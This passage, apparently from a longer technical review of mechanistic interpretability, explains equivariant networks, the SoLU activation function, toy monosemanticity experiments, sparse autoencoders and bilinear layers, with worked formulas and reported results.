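In symbols, W₁P = Q₁W₁, where W₁ contains the first layer's weights, P mirrors the pixels, and Q₁ rearranges the hidden neurons. The tying rule for equivariant layers came from the same equation. The second layer's weights haven't changed, so identifiability also gives W₂Q₁ = Q₂W₂, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

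For example, take a network with two pixels, a and b, and the output

tanh(3a + b) + tanh(a + 3b)

Swapping the pixels turns each hidden neuron into the other, so the output stays the same. If the second neuron were missing, swapping the pixels would change the output. A neuron needs no separate partner only if the swap leaves it unchanged, as with tanh(2a + 2b), or just flips its sign, as with tanh(a − b).

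Where the theorem applies, a reverse engineer could look for families in a symmetric network systematically, by transforming each neuron in the first layer, searching for its partner, and using the resulting rearrangement to find partners in the next layer. The trained weights may need cleaning up first, because a neuron with no outgoing connections can have any incoming weights without affecting the output, and these may break the symmetry. Setting them to zero gives an equivalent network with equivariant layers, which can be explained in terms of families even if the original weights didn't quite fit.

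The theorem also implies that a network built from equivariant layers can compute every symmetric function that an ordinary network of the same size can, as long as the designer chooses the right arrangement of copies. It doesn't show which arrangement is right, or whether building in symmetry works better than letting the network learn it.

The main limitation is the identifiability condition. Mathematicians have proved that it holds for tanh networks and several other kinds, but it remains an open problem for deep networks with ReLU and for deep networks with standard attention. The paper also leaves out skip connections, which create the residual stream in a transformer. ReLU is difficult because

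ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

A pair of ReLU neurons can therefore pass a number on unchanged, as if there were no activation function. This lets the network represent a symmetry without neurons that simply swap places.

InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so the theorem does not explain its curve detectors. The network also isn't exactly symmetric, since nothing in its design or task requires it to give a photograph the same label when the photograph is upside down. A simpler explanation is that curves occur in all orientations even in upright photographs, so detecting every orientation is useful.

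Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated the theorem with small networks trained on CIFAR-10. During the second half of training, they added a penalty for treating an image and its mirror image differently. In the tanh networks, the first layer contained symmetric filters and mirrored pairs, some with their signs reversed. They also trained a network to reproduce its input using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that satisfies the same equation. Many of its filters were instead paired with their negatives, which let the layer bypass the activation function. In another network, two of the eight attention heads swapped roles when the image was mirrored. These examples show that the predicted patterns can occur, but not how common they are in larger networks.

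### How much symmetry networks learn

Inspecting neurons by hand is too slow for comparing hundreds of networks. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, used an automatic measure instead. They transform an image by a tiny amount, undo the transformation in the output, and calculate how fast the output changes:

L(x) = d/dt [gₜ⁻¹ · f(gₜ · x)] at t = 0

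Here x is the image, f is the network, and gₜ is a transformation such as a rotation by angle t. If the output is a label instead of an image, there is nothing to undo. L(x) is zero if the network is perfectly equivariant. The overall score is the squared size of L(x), divided by the number of outputs and averaged over many images.

They applied this measure to 410 image classifiers. More accurate networks were generally more equivariant to shifts, rotations and shearing. Convolutional networks were no more equivariant to shifts than equally accurate transformers, even though convolution has this symmetry built in. Convolution guarantees equivariance only for shifts by whole pixels, whereas the measure uses much smaller shifts. Activation functions and layers that skip pixels can cause aliasing, in which patterns too fine for the pixel grid appear as coarser patterns that move by the wrong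 amount when the image shifts. Larger networks, more data and better training methods generally reduced the equivariance error more than a filter designed to prevent aliasing did.

Networks can also learn rotation well. Gruver and colleagues took a transformer pretrained on other images and fine-tuned it on rotated digits. Its error was 1.14 per cent, half that of Cohen and Welling's quarter-turn network.

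A good score doesn't prove that a network contains feature families, because it measures how the output responds to tiny transformations, and neurons that aren't copies of one another could produce the same response. The networks' learned equivariance was also weaker on test images than on training images, and weaker still on medical images, which looked very different from the training data. So an analyst who finds a family using ordinary photographs should check that it holds on other kinds of image.

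*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) provides more detailed evidence from much smaller networks. These networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine two members of a finite group. For example, given two rotations of a square, such a network would output the single rotation with the same effect. Applying a further transformation g to the first input applies g to the correct answer too, because (ga)b = g(ab). The trained networks were approximately equivariant in each input. Recognising this let the researchers combine two earlier explanations into a more complete one, which they verified for a large fraction of the networks. Symmetry therefore helped them understand what the networks compute, although the task is unusually symmetric.

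Language models may have feature families too. Elhage and colleagues found three neurons in early layers that respond to the token "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. Many other neurons followed the same pattern, "token X in language Y", and could be seen as a family with two variables. If the pattern were perfectly regular, 110 parts, one for each token and one for each language, could describe 1,000 neurons covering 100 tokens in ten languages.

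Elhage and colleagues suggest that this could be a starting point for finding an abstract kind of equivariance, but they did not study it in detail. Such equivariance would be hard to build into a network, because a rotation moves every pixel to a known place, but translation between languages has no such fixed rule. For example, the German "die" can mean "the", "who" or "which", depending on the sentence.

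## SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons readable (2022)

Elhage and colleagues found the "die" neurons in language models they had altered to make neurons easier to read. They pointed out that people who reverse engineer neural networks have an unusual advantage, because they can also design the machine that the program runs on. Some designs may be much easier to decode than others that perform equally well.

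The team at Anthropic, an AI company, had already reverse engineered small transformers that contained only attention layers. They had made very little progress on MLP layers, where many neurons were polysemantic, and this was true of even the first MLP layer in a model. If superposition was the cause, they could either train networks with less of it or separate the features after training. They expected the first approach to be easier and tried it by replacing the activation function.

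### How SoLU works

Many transformers use GELU, which multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1:

GELU(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.7x)

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, so large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged and large negative ones come out close to zero. Each neuron's output depends only on its own input. SoLU, short for softmax linear unit, puts a softmax in place of the sigmoid:

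SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer. The softmax values are positive and add up to 1, so a neuron with a large input takes a large share and leaves less for the others. Neuroscientists call this kind of competition lateral inhibition.

The paper illustrates the effect with a layer of four neurons:

| Inputs | Softmax values | SoLU outputs |
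|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

In the first row, the larger inputs are four times the smaller ones, but the larger outputs are 80 times the smaller ones. The other two rows show why SoLU favours features that have a neuron to themselves. As vectors, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length. The first, a feature on one neuron, keeps 95 per cent of its length after SoLU, while the second, a feature spread evenly over four neurons, becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and keeps only a quarter.

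SoLU is a much looser constraint than weight sharing. Weight sharing guarantees that a group convolution keeps its symmetry throughout training, while SoLU only discourages features spread over several neurons. Training can still produce such features if they are useful enough.

### The effect on capability

In early experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and larger models lost more performance. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, because a network that benefits from superposition should perform worse when its activation function discourages it.

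Elhage and colleagues thought such a penalty would stop companies from using SoLU. A company that spends millions of dollars training a model would have to spend millions more to get the same performance.

They got the performance back by adding a LayerNorm immediately after SoLU. At first they saw this as a way to correct the scale of the activations, which can become very small in a wide layer. For example, a neuron with an input of 4 outputs 3.79 if the other three neurons in its layer have inputs of zero. With 3,071 such neurons instead of three, it outputs only 0.07.

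The team then trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they used SoLU with the extra LayerNorm. The models had between 1 and 64 layers, and the largest had about 50 billion parameters. At every size, the SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large, and for the largest model the figure was 1.01. The researchers thought these differences were probably random noise.

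They also compared the models on seven standard tests. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and the ordinary ones at trivia questions, but neither type was better overall. SoLU slowed training by less than 1 per cent. The researchers reused training settings from earlier ordinary models without tuning them for SoLU, so the comparison may slightly underestimate the SoLU models.

Two models can have similar scores even if their hidden layers carry different information. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Brown, Godfrey and colleagues looked for such differences by stitching models together, which means connecting the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and training only a linear layer between them. Early GELU layers worked better with late SoLU layers than early SoLU layers did with late GELU layers.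 Brown and colleagues suspect SoLU reduces how much useful information the hidden layers can hold. Their models had only three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters, so the difference may not appear in larger ones.

### Could people read more of the neurons?

The team ran its blinded test on models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. A neuron passed if an evaluator could find, within two minutes, a single rule that described most of its strongest firings. The evaluators were some of the paper's authors.

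In the models with up to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of the ordinary neurons passed, compared with about 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33 and 42 per cent.

With only 60 neurons sampled from each model, chance would typically shift the difference between two models by about 9 percentage points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of roughly 25 points at four model sizes, but it could easily explain the 9-point gap in the largest models, which amounts to about five neurons. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless count that gap as a small gain.

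The researchers don't know why the benefit shrank. One possibility is that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. They had this impression when exploring the 64-layer model. But if that were the whole explanation, the pass rate should also have fallen in the ordinary model, where it hardly changed. Another possibility is that SoLU has less effect on how very deep networks train. The gain was still large at 12 billion parameters, so tests on smaller models would not have revealed the problem.

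SoLU accounted for only part of the improvement. The team also trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, and its pass rate was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models. This estimate is rough because it too comes from 60 neurons at a single model size.

The size of the gain also depended on the evaluator. All three evaluators passed about 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons, so the one who was strictest with the ordinary neurons found the largest gain. When they discussed the results afterwards, this evaluator seemed to have been less willing to ignore weak activations.

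Another weakness is that the evaluators saw only snippets in which the neuron fired. If a neuron fired on phrases about classical music but not on phrases about jazz, an evaluator could easily conclude that it detects music in general, because they wouldn't see that it doesn't fire on jazz.

### What the readable neurons do

In a one-layer model, researchers can also use a neuron's output weights to check what it does. No later layer processes the neuron's output before the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. Ignoring LayerNorm, multiplying the output weights by this matrix shows how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score.

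The researchers used this method on a neuron that seemed to fire only on base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The neuron raised the scores of tokens with random-looking mixtures of capital and small letters, and lowered the scores of common English words. It therefore makes the model more likely to predict base64 when the text is already base64. The snippets and the weights both support this interpretation, so it is more reliable than one based on snippets alone.

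In larger models, the neurons' roles vary with depth. Many neurons in early layers respond to words that have been split into several tokens. One fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending". Neurons in the middle layers often represent more abstract ideas, such as a number that counts people rather than things. Some neurons in late layers help split words back into tokens. One fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model write "stragglers".

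The team could not find most of these things before they had SoLU models, and the difference was especially large in the early layers. However, they did not search ordinary models the same way for comparison, or thoroughly test most of the individual interpretations.

### How LayerNorm can restore hidden features

The extra LayerNorm undoes part of what SoLU does. Because LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, making every activation α times larger leaves the result unchanged:

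LN(αx) = LN(x) for any positive α

The denominator of the softmax, Z = Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), is the same for every neuron in the layer, so it cancels in the same way:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Z) = LN(x · exp(x))

Dividing by Z gives each neuron a share of a fixed total, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others. This changes the activations that an analyst reads but has no effect on the rest of the network. One could train a model with x · exp(x) as its activation function and switch to SoLU afterwards without changing its predictions. The exponential does affect the rest of the network, because it widens the gap between large and small inputs.

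A feature can be hard to see after SoLU and still affect the predictions. Suppose, for example, that the first of four neurons represents only feature A, and feature B is spread over the third and fourth.

| Features present | Inputs | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0.37, 0.37) | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |
| A and B | (4, 0, 1, 1) | (3.58, 0, 0.04, 0.04) | (1.73, −0.60, −0.57, −0.57) |

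When B is present alone, its neurons are only weakly active after SoLU, at 0.37. LayerNorm then scales them up to the values they would have if their inputs were 4 instead of 1. When A is also present, B almost disappears. After LayerNorm, B's neurons differ by just 0.03 from the second neuron, which represents nothing.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU models contain two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present. The others, which they describe as "smuggled" through SoLU, have a large effect only when no dominant feature is active. Someone who studied only the activations before LayerNorm, as the evaluators did, could miss the smuggled features and wrongly believe they understood the whole layer.

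To look for the second tier, the researchers collected snippets that activated a neuron at many different levels, both before and after LayerNorm. Neurons that had seemed to follow one rule had many more exceptions after LayerNorm, especially among weak activations. One researcher then examined a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they described parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand snippets by whether they fitted this description, and found that weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to it after LayerNorm than before. The difference was striking, but he checked only this neuron and knew which set each snippet came from.

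The question was still open the following year, when Neel Nanda (2023), who co-wrote the SoLU paper, suggested several further tests in *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*. One was to look for neurons that are weakly active before LayerNorm but have a large direct effect on the prediction. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) tried this in a one-layer SoLU model in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*. They set weak activations to zero after LayerNorm and measured the change in loss, but found no distinct group of influential neurons. They did this work quickly at a hackathon and did not check it carefully, so it is not strong evidence against hidden features.

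Performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features, and recovered when LayerNorm made it possible to restore them. Elhage and colleagues call this "circumstantial" evidence that superposition causes polysemanticity. LayerNorm may also have helped by correcting the scale of the activations, which is why they originally added it, and their experiments do not separate the two effects.

### Why the readability score was misleading

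The researchers' later doubts about judging neurons by their strongest activations apply especially to SoLU, which was designed to make strong activations easy to interpret. SoLU can move unrelated features into weak activations, which the evaluators never saw, so a neuron may pass the test without having lost any of its other meanings. The rise from 35 to 60 per cent is good evidence that more neurons have one dominant meaning, but it doesn't show that they have no others. Researchers later argued that even very sparse activations don't guarantee that a neuron has only one meaning.

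Even a neuron's dominant meaning can depend on which texts researchers use to study it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in BERT, an earlier language model, whose strongest firings suggested a different meaning in each of three collections of text. Many other neurons behaved similarly.

According to Barez and colleagues, SoLU's main limitation is the loophole that LayerNorm creates. They conclude that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive to use superposition. They see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by setting most of its weights to zero. Other researchers have removed LayerNorm instead.

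### Why the researchers still saw SoLU as progress

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the hidden features might be harder to study than in an ordinary model, but they still considered SoLU an improvement because they now understood many more features, including some in the first MLP layer. Knowing roughly what to expect at each depth had also helped in their earlier work on image networks.

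"Softmax Linear Units" treats SoLU itself as less important than the general lesson that two networks can perform equally well even though one is much easier to read. That makes it worth searching for more readable designs. But readable neurons would not be enough to explain a large model. GPT-3 has millions of neurons, and even a correct description of each one would not give an overall picture of what the model does.

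Later work gave some support to the idea that the activation function affects how readable neurons are. In OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote explanations of neurons in other language models. Most explanations scored poorly, but the scores improved when the researchers trained those models with different activation functions.

SoLU has mainly been useful for research. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) introduced an automatic way to describe the token sequences that activate a neuron, and tested it on a six-layer SoLU model because that model's neurons were easier to interpret. A review, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), counts this choice of model as a weakness of the method, since few language models use SoLU.

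A special activation function is also less necessary if ordinary neurons are already useful for tracing circuits. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a language model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

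## Why researchers turned to analysis after training (2022–2023)

SoLU made more neurons readable, but other features seemed to survive in the weak activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with superposition: train networks that have none, separate the features after training, or combine the two. The team at Anthropic tried all three. A year later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that the team had given up on training networks without superposition, and much of the field did the same.

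### Steering toy networks towards single-meaning neurons

Prevention had looked promising in a small experiment. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks on a task whose features were all known. Each example contained about eight of 512 possible features, with strengths between 0 and 1. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 strengths into 64 numbers, from which the network had to recover the original strengths. The network had one hidden layer, usually with 1,024 ReLU neurons, and its loss was the sum of the squared differences between its outputs and the correct strengths.

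To score a neuron, the researchers switched on each feature alone at full strength, then divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of all its responses. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to two features scores 0.5. They called a neuron monosemantic (having a single meaning) if it scored above 0.999.

Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, produced networks with the same loss but very different neurons. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

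The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which work as thresholds. Because 512 features share 64 numbers, a neuron tuned to one feature also picks up faint signals from others. If this interference comes to 0.2 and the bias is −0.4, the sum is −0.2, which ReLU turns into zero. If the neuron's own feature has strength 0.9, the neuron outputs 0.5, which the output weights can scale back up.

This suggested a way to steer training towards monosemantic networks. The researchers started every bias near −1, so low that no neuron fired and the network could not learn. A small decay term then slowly pulled the biases towards zero until neurons began to fire, and the researchers switched it off for the second half of training. The method produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, with about the same loss as before.

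The effect of monosemanticity on loss depended on the number of neurons. With 16 to 128 neurons, the loss was the same whether or not the biases started out negative. With 256 to 512, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse, and with more neurons than the 512 features, they did better. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that polysemantic neurons compensate for having too few neurons. Extra neurons require more compute, however, since doubling the layer's size doubles its arithmetic. The researchers tried to save compute by leaving out connections at random, but this raised the loss so much that fully connected layers did better for the same compute.

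Even the cleanest networks with 64 inputs had 65 polysemantic neurons, and those with 32 inputs had 33. The researchers could not explain why there was always at least one more polysemantic neuron than inputs. Together, these neurons slightly raise the output for each feature in proportion to its strength, so an analyst can explain what the group does without finding a meaning for any single neuron.

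The method was fragile. On a harder task that involved computing absolute values, negative starting biases did not reliably work unless the decay was slower or the learning rate higher. Almost no monosemantic neurons remained when about 128 features, twice the number of inputs, were present at once. A more basic limit was that the main task rewarded the network for recovering each feature separately, whereas a language model only has to predict the next token. Bricken and colleagues, who included Jermyn and Schiefer, later wrote that experiments on more realistic tasks suggested the equal loss was specific to the original task.

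### Why cross-entropy favours shared neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time. This ruled out superposition, which needs several neurons to be active together, but the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. The researchers argue that cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss that language models train on, can favour polysemantic neurons even where superposition is impossible.

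For example, suppose a text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each feature leads to a different next token. The model has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model is certain of the next token a quarter of the time. Otherwise it has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is

¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens, and its loss is

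ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The polysemantic neuron does better by 0.13 nats, even though a single neuron leaves no room for superposition. This is because an on-off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time, and most features of real text are much rarer than that. Arabic script, for example, made up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the team's training data, so an on-off neuron reserved for it would almost never fire.

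Squared error gives a different result. The table shows the results of both losses on the example, first with equally common features and then with A slightly more common than the others.

| Frequency of A, B, C, D (%) | Loss | Neuron fires on A only | Neuron fires on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | Cross-entropy | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | Squared error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 34, 22, 22, 22 | Cross-entropy | 0.73 | 0.68 |
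| 34, 22, 22, 22 | Squared error | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The difference comes from how heavily each loss function penalises a blind guess. Guessing evenly among n tokens gives a loss of ln n under cross-entropy and 1 − 1/n under squared error. For 2, 3 and 100 tokens, the loss is 0.69, 1.10 and 4.61 under cross-entropy, but 0.50, 0.67 and 0.99 under squared error. Squared error hardly penalises a model for lumping many features together, so a neuron can respond to one feature and ignore the rest with little increase in loss. This may partly explain why giving neurons single meanings raised the loss so little in the toy networks, which were trained on squared error.

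The argument depends on a shortage of neurons. With four neurons, one for each feature, the model's loss would be zero, so mixing features could not reduce it. A shortage is realistic for language, which probably has far more features than a layer has neurons. Even so, the argument only rules out a language model whose neurons are all monosemantic. A design could still make neurons more readable on average, as SoLU did. The argument is also about which neurons fire, and has little bearing on constraints on the connections between them. Researchers later returned to design by setting almost all of a model's weights to zero. Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, of the nodes they examined in such models had exactly one meaning across the training data.

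### Finding features in an unchanged model

The alternative is to leave the model as it is and train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on its activations. The autoencoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c), then x̂ = W_d f + b

Here Wₑ and W_d are weights, and b and c are biases. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many active features. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature in the model's activations. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained on eight billion activation vectors and learned between 512 and 131,072 features. Because the autoencoder's main loss is squared error, its training rewards merging features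 less than the language model's training does.

One of the learned features responds to Arabic script, which accounts for 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature fires and 98 per cent of those on which it fires strongly. Removing the feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron has the same function. The researchers checked the 20 strongest examples for each neuron and found just one snippet of Arabic. They also shuffled the transformer's trained weights and ran the method again. Most of the interpretable features it found this time responded only to single tokens, so the richer features depend on what the model learned.

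An autoencoder gives the analyst more parts to understand, though each should take less effort. The version Bricken and colleagues studied most closely replaced 512 neurons with 4,096 features. The number of parts also depends on the size the researcher chooses. The autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64 text, while the one with 4,096 had three. One of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. The team suggests treating such features as a family with two variables, token and context, much like the "die" neurons in SoLU models.

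The best argument for this approach is that it leaves the model unchanged, so the model loses no capability. Researchers can study models that companies have already trained, including very large ones such as GPT-4. If the features turn out badly, they can train another autoencoder instead of another language model. They can also look for more features than the model has neurons, which no constraint on single neurons allows. By early 2025, this family of methods was the most popular way to break a model into parts without labelled examples, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field.

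### The cost moves to the explanation

Advocates of built-in constraints reply that post hoc methods leave the model unchanged but explain it less accurately. Researchers measure this inaccuracy by replacing the model's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and checking how much worse the model's predictions become. In the one-layer model, this did 21 per cent as much damage as removing the MLP layer. The largest autoencoder reduced the figure to 5.5 per cent, but it had 256 features for every neuron.

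The gap matters more in a large model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites an experiment in which GPT-4, with a 16-million-feature autoencoder inserted, performed like a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Someone who understood all those features would still not understand much of what makes GPT-4 better than that weaker model. Errors can also build up across layers. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer transformer with a related tool. The modified model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

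The other objection is that the features may partly come from the autoencoder used to find them. Gao and colleagues write that circuits traced through learned features may reflect "the chosen abstractions" as well as the model's own mechanisms. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features, although common and clear ones tend to come back.

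*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones. Yet their reconstructions captured 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, which would normally be considered good. The fourth design, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once, recovered 43 per cent of the features.

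They then trained autoencoders on a real language model while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked about as well for editing the model's behaviour. The partly random versions could still learn a good deal. In one version, each feature's direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the scores than against autoencoders. A high interpretability score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

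### Where the exchange stands

Sparse autoencoders have also done worse than expected in practical tests. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training examples. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, and the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods did about as well as autoencoders on several tasks, though it does not rule out other uses. Probes need labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of, so these tests are weak evidence of how well autoencoders discover unexpected features.

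Few researchers took this as a reason to go back to SoLU. The DeepMind team instead moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its December 2025 statement, recommends working directly on safety problems and judging methods by how well they do on measurable tasks.

Other researchers did return to designing models to be interpretable. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) groups recent attempts under five design principles, including sparse activations. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could explain many individual weights in models with few connections, but not in ordinary models. The old objection about cost still applies. Gao and colleagues concede that models with few connections are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities", and hope to use them partly to explain ordinary models.

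Researchers have also returned to the combined approach. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model around a fixed autoencoder, so that the model's activations become sparse combinations of the autoencoder's features. The model largely keeps its performance on the tasks tested, and the features describe activations it actually uses. However, the explanation applies to the fine-tuned model, which differs slightly from the original.

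## Changing the nonlinear parts so that weights can be analysed directly (2023–2025)

A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active in a layer, but it doesn't show how the layer's weights compute them. It also depends on its training data, so it can miss anything the network does only on unusual inputs. Some researchers have therefore tried to make the weights readable by replacing a network's nonlinear parts with simpler ones.

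### Why ReLU gets in the way

The weights of a purely linear network are easy to analyse. Multiplying two layers' weight matrices together gives a single matrix, and each entry is the total effect of one input on one output. This no longer works when there is an activation function between the layers. For example, take two inputs and two ReLU neurons whose outputs are added together:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂|

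The network computes the distance between its two inputs, but multiplying the weights gives each input a total effect of 1 − 1 = 0, which would mean that the network ignores both. To get the correct effects from the weights, the analyst has to know which neuron is on. If x₁ is larger, only the first neuron is on, and x₁ and x₂ have effects of 1 and −1. If x₂ is larger, only the second neuron is on, and the signs reverse.

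A layer of n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ of these on-off patterns, far too many to examine one by one, so researchers usually run the network on real data and study the patterns that occur.

### The bilinear layer

Many current language models use gated MLP layers. Each neuron in such a layer computes two weighted sums of the inputs, passes one of them through an activation function, and multiplies the results. A bilinear layer leaves out the activation function:

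g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

W and V are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Neuron a outputs (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x), where wₐ and vₐ are its rows in the two matrices. The layer is still nonlinear, since doubling the input quadruples the output, but each output is just a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs.

Suppose an analyst wants to know what makes an image classifier answer "5". If uₐ is the weight from neuron a to the score for that answer, the score is

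Σₐ uₐ(wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σₐ uₐwₐvₐᵀ

The entry of Q in row i and column j is the weight on the product xᵢxⱼ. Because xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, the analyst can replace each of their two weights with the average of both. This makes Q symmetric without changing the score.

A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses. The factor for each one is its eigenvalue λ. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, then

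xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector is an input pattern. An input that matches it raises the score if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative, and patterns whose eigenvalues are larger in absolute value affect the score more. The analyst can study the patterns separately because the formula never multiplies one by another. The formula is also exact for every input. Because it squares how closely the input matches each pattern, the exact negative of a pattern also counts as a match.

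The smallest example is the product x₁x₂, which a single neuron computes if w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The symmetric Q has zeros on its diagonal and ½ in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are +½ in the direction (1, 1) and −½ in the direction (1, −1), so

x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

For the input (3, 1), the two terms are 4 and 1, and their difference is 3, the product of the inputs. For the input (3, 0), both terms are 2.25 and cancel. The output is zero unless both inputs are active, as in a logical AND. An analyst who finds one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size should therefore suspect that the layer is combining two signals in this way.

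The eigenvectors don't depend on how the layer divides the computation among its neurons. Two neurons could together compute the same product, one by squaring x₁ + x₂ and the other by squaring x₁ − x₂, without changing Q. The analyst can therefore skip interpreting individual neurons, including polysemantic ones.

Superposition remains a problem. Suppose a layer's input represents three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the score is the sum of their squared readings. This sum is always 1.5 times the squared length of x, so both eigenvalues of Q are 1.5 and any two perpendicular directions are valid eigenvectors. An analyst therefore cannot tell from Q that there are three features.

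### Reading an image classifier from its weights

In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) proposed bilinear layers as an aid to reverse engineering. An earlier mathematical framework for transformers covered only models without MLP layers, and Sharkey showed how to extend it to models with bilinear MLP layers. The note also suggests, more speculatively, that researchers could study how a layer constructs its features instead of listing them all, since a large model might have an enormous number of them.

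The note was theoretical. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on trained networks in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. They began with small classifiers for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, each with one bilinear layer, and calculated the eigenvectors for every class.

Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large enough to matter. The two most important positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 match its top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two match its lower part. The negative ones are harder to interpret, but generally match shapes that a 5 shouldn't have, such as an upward curve at the top right. For clothing, the main eigenvectors detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per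 cent. When the researchers retrained a network from a different random start, its leading eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 with the original ones (identical directions score 1).

The patterns were this clear only when the researchers added random noise to the training images. Without noise, the eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels near the edges of the image. This made them harder to read but also showed that the network had learned accidental details of its training data.

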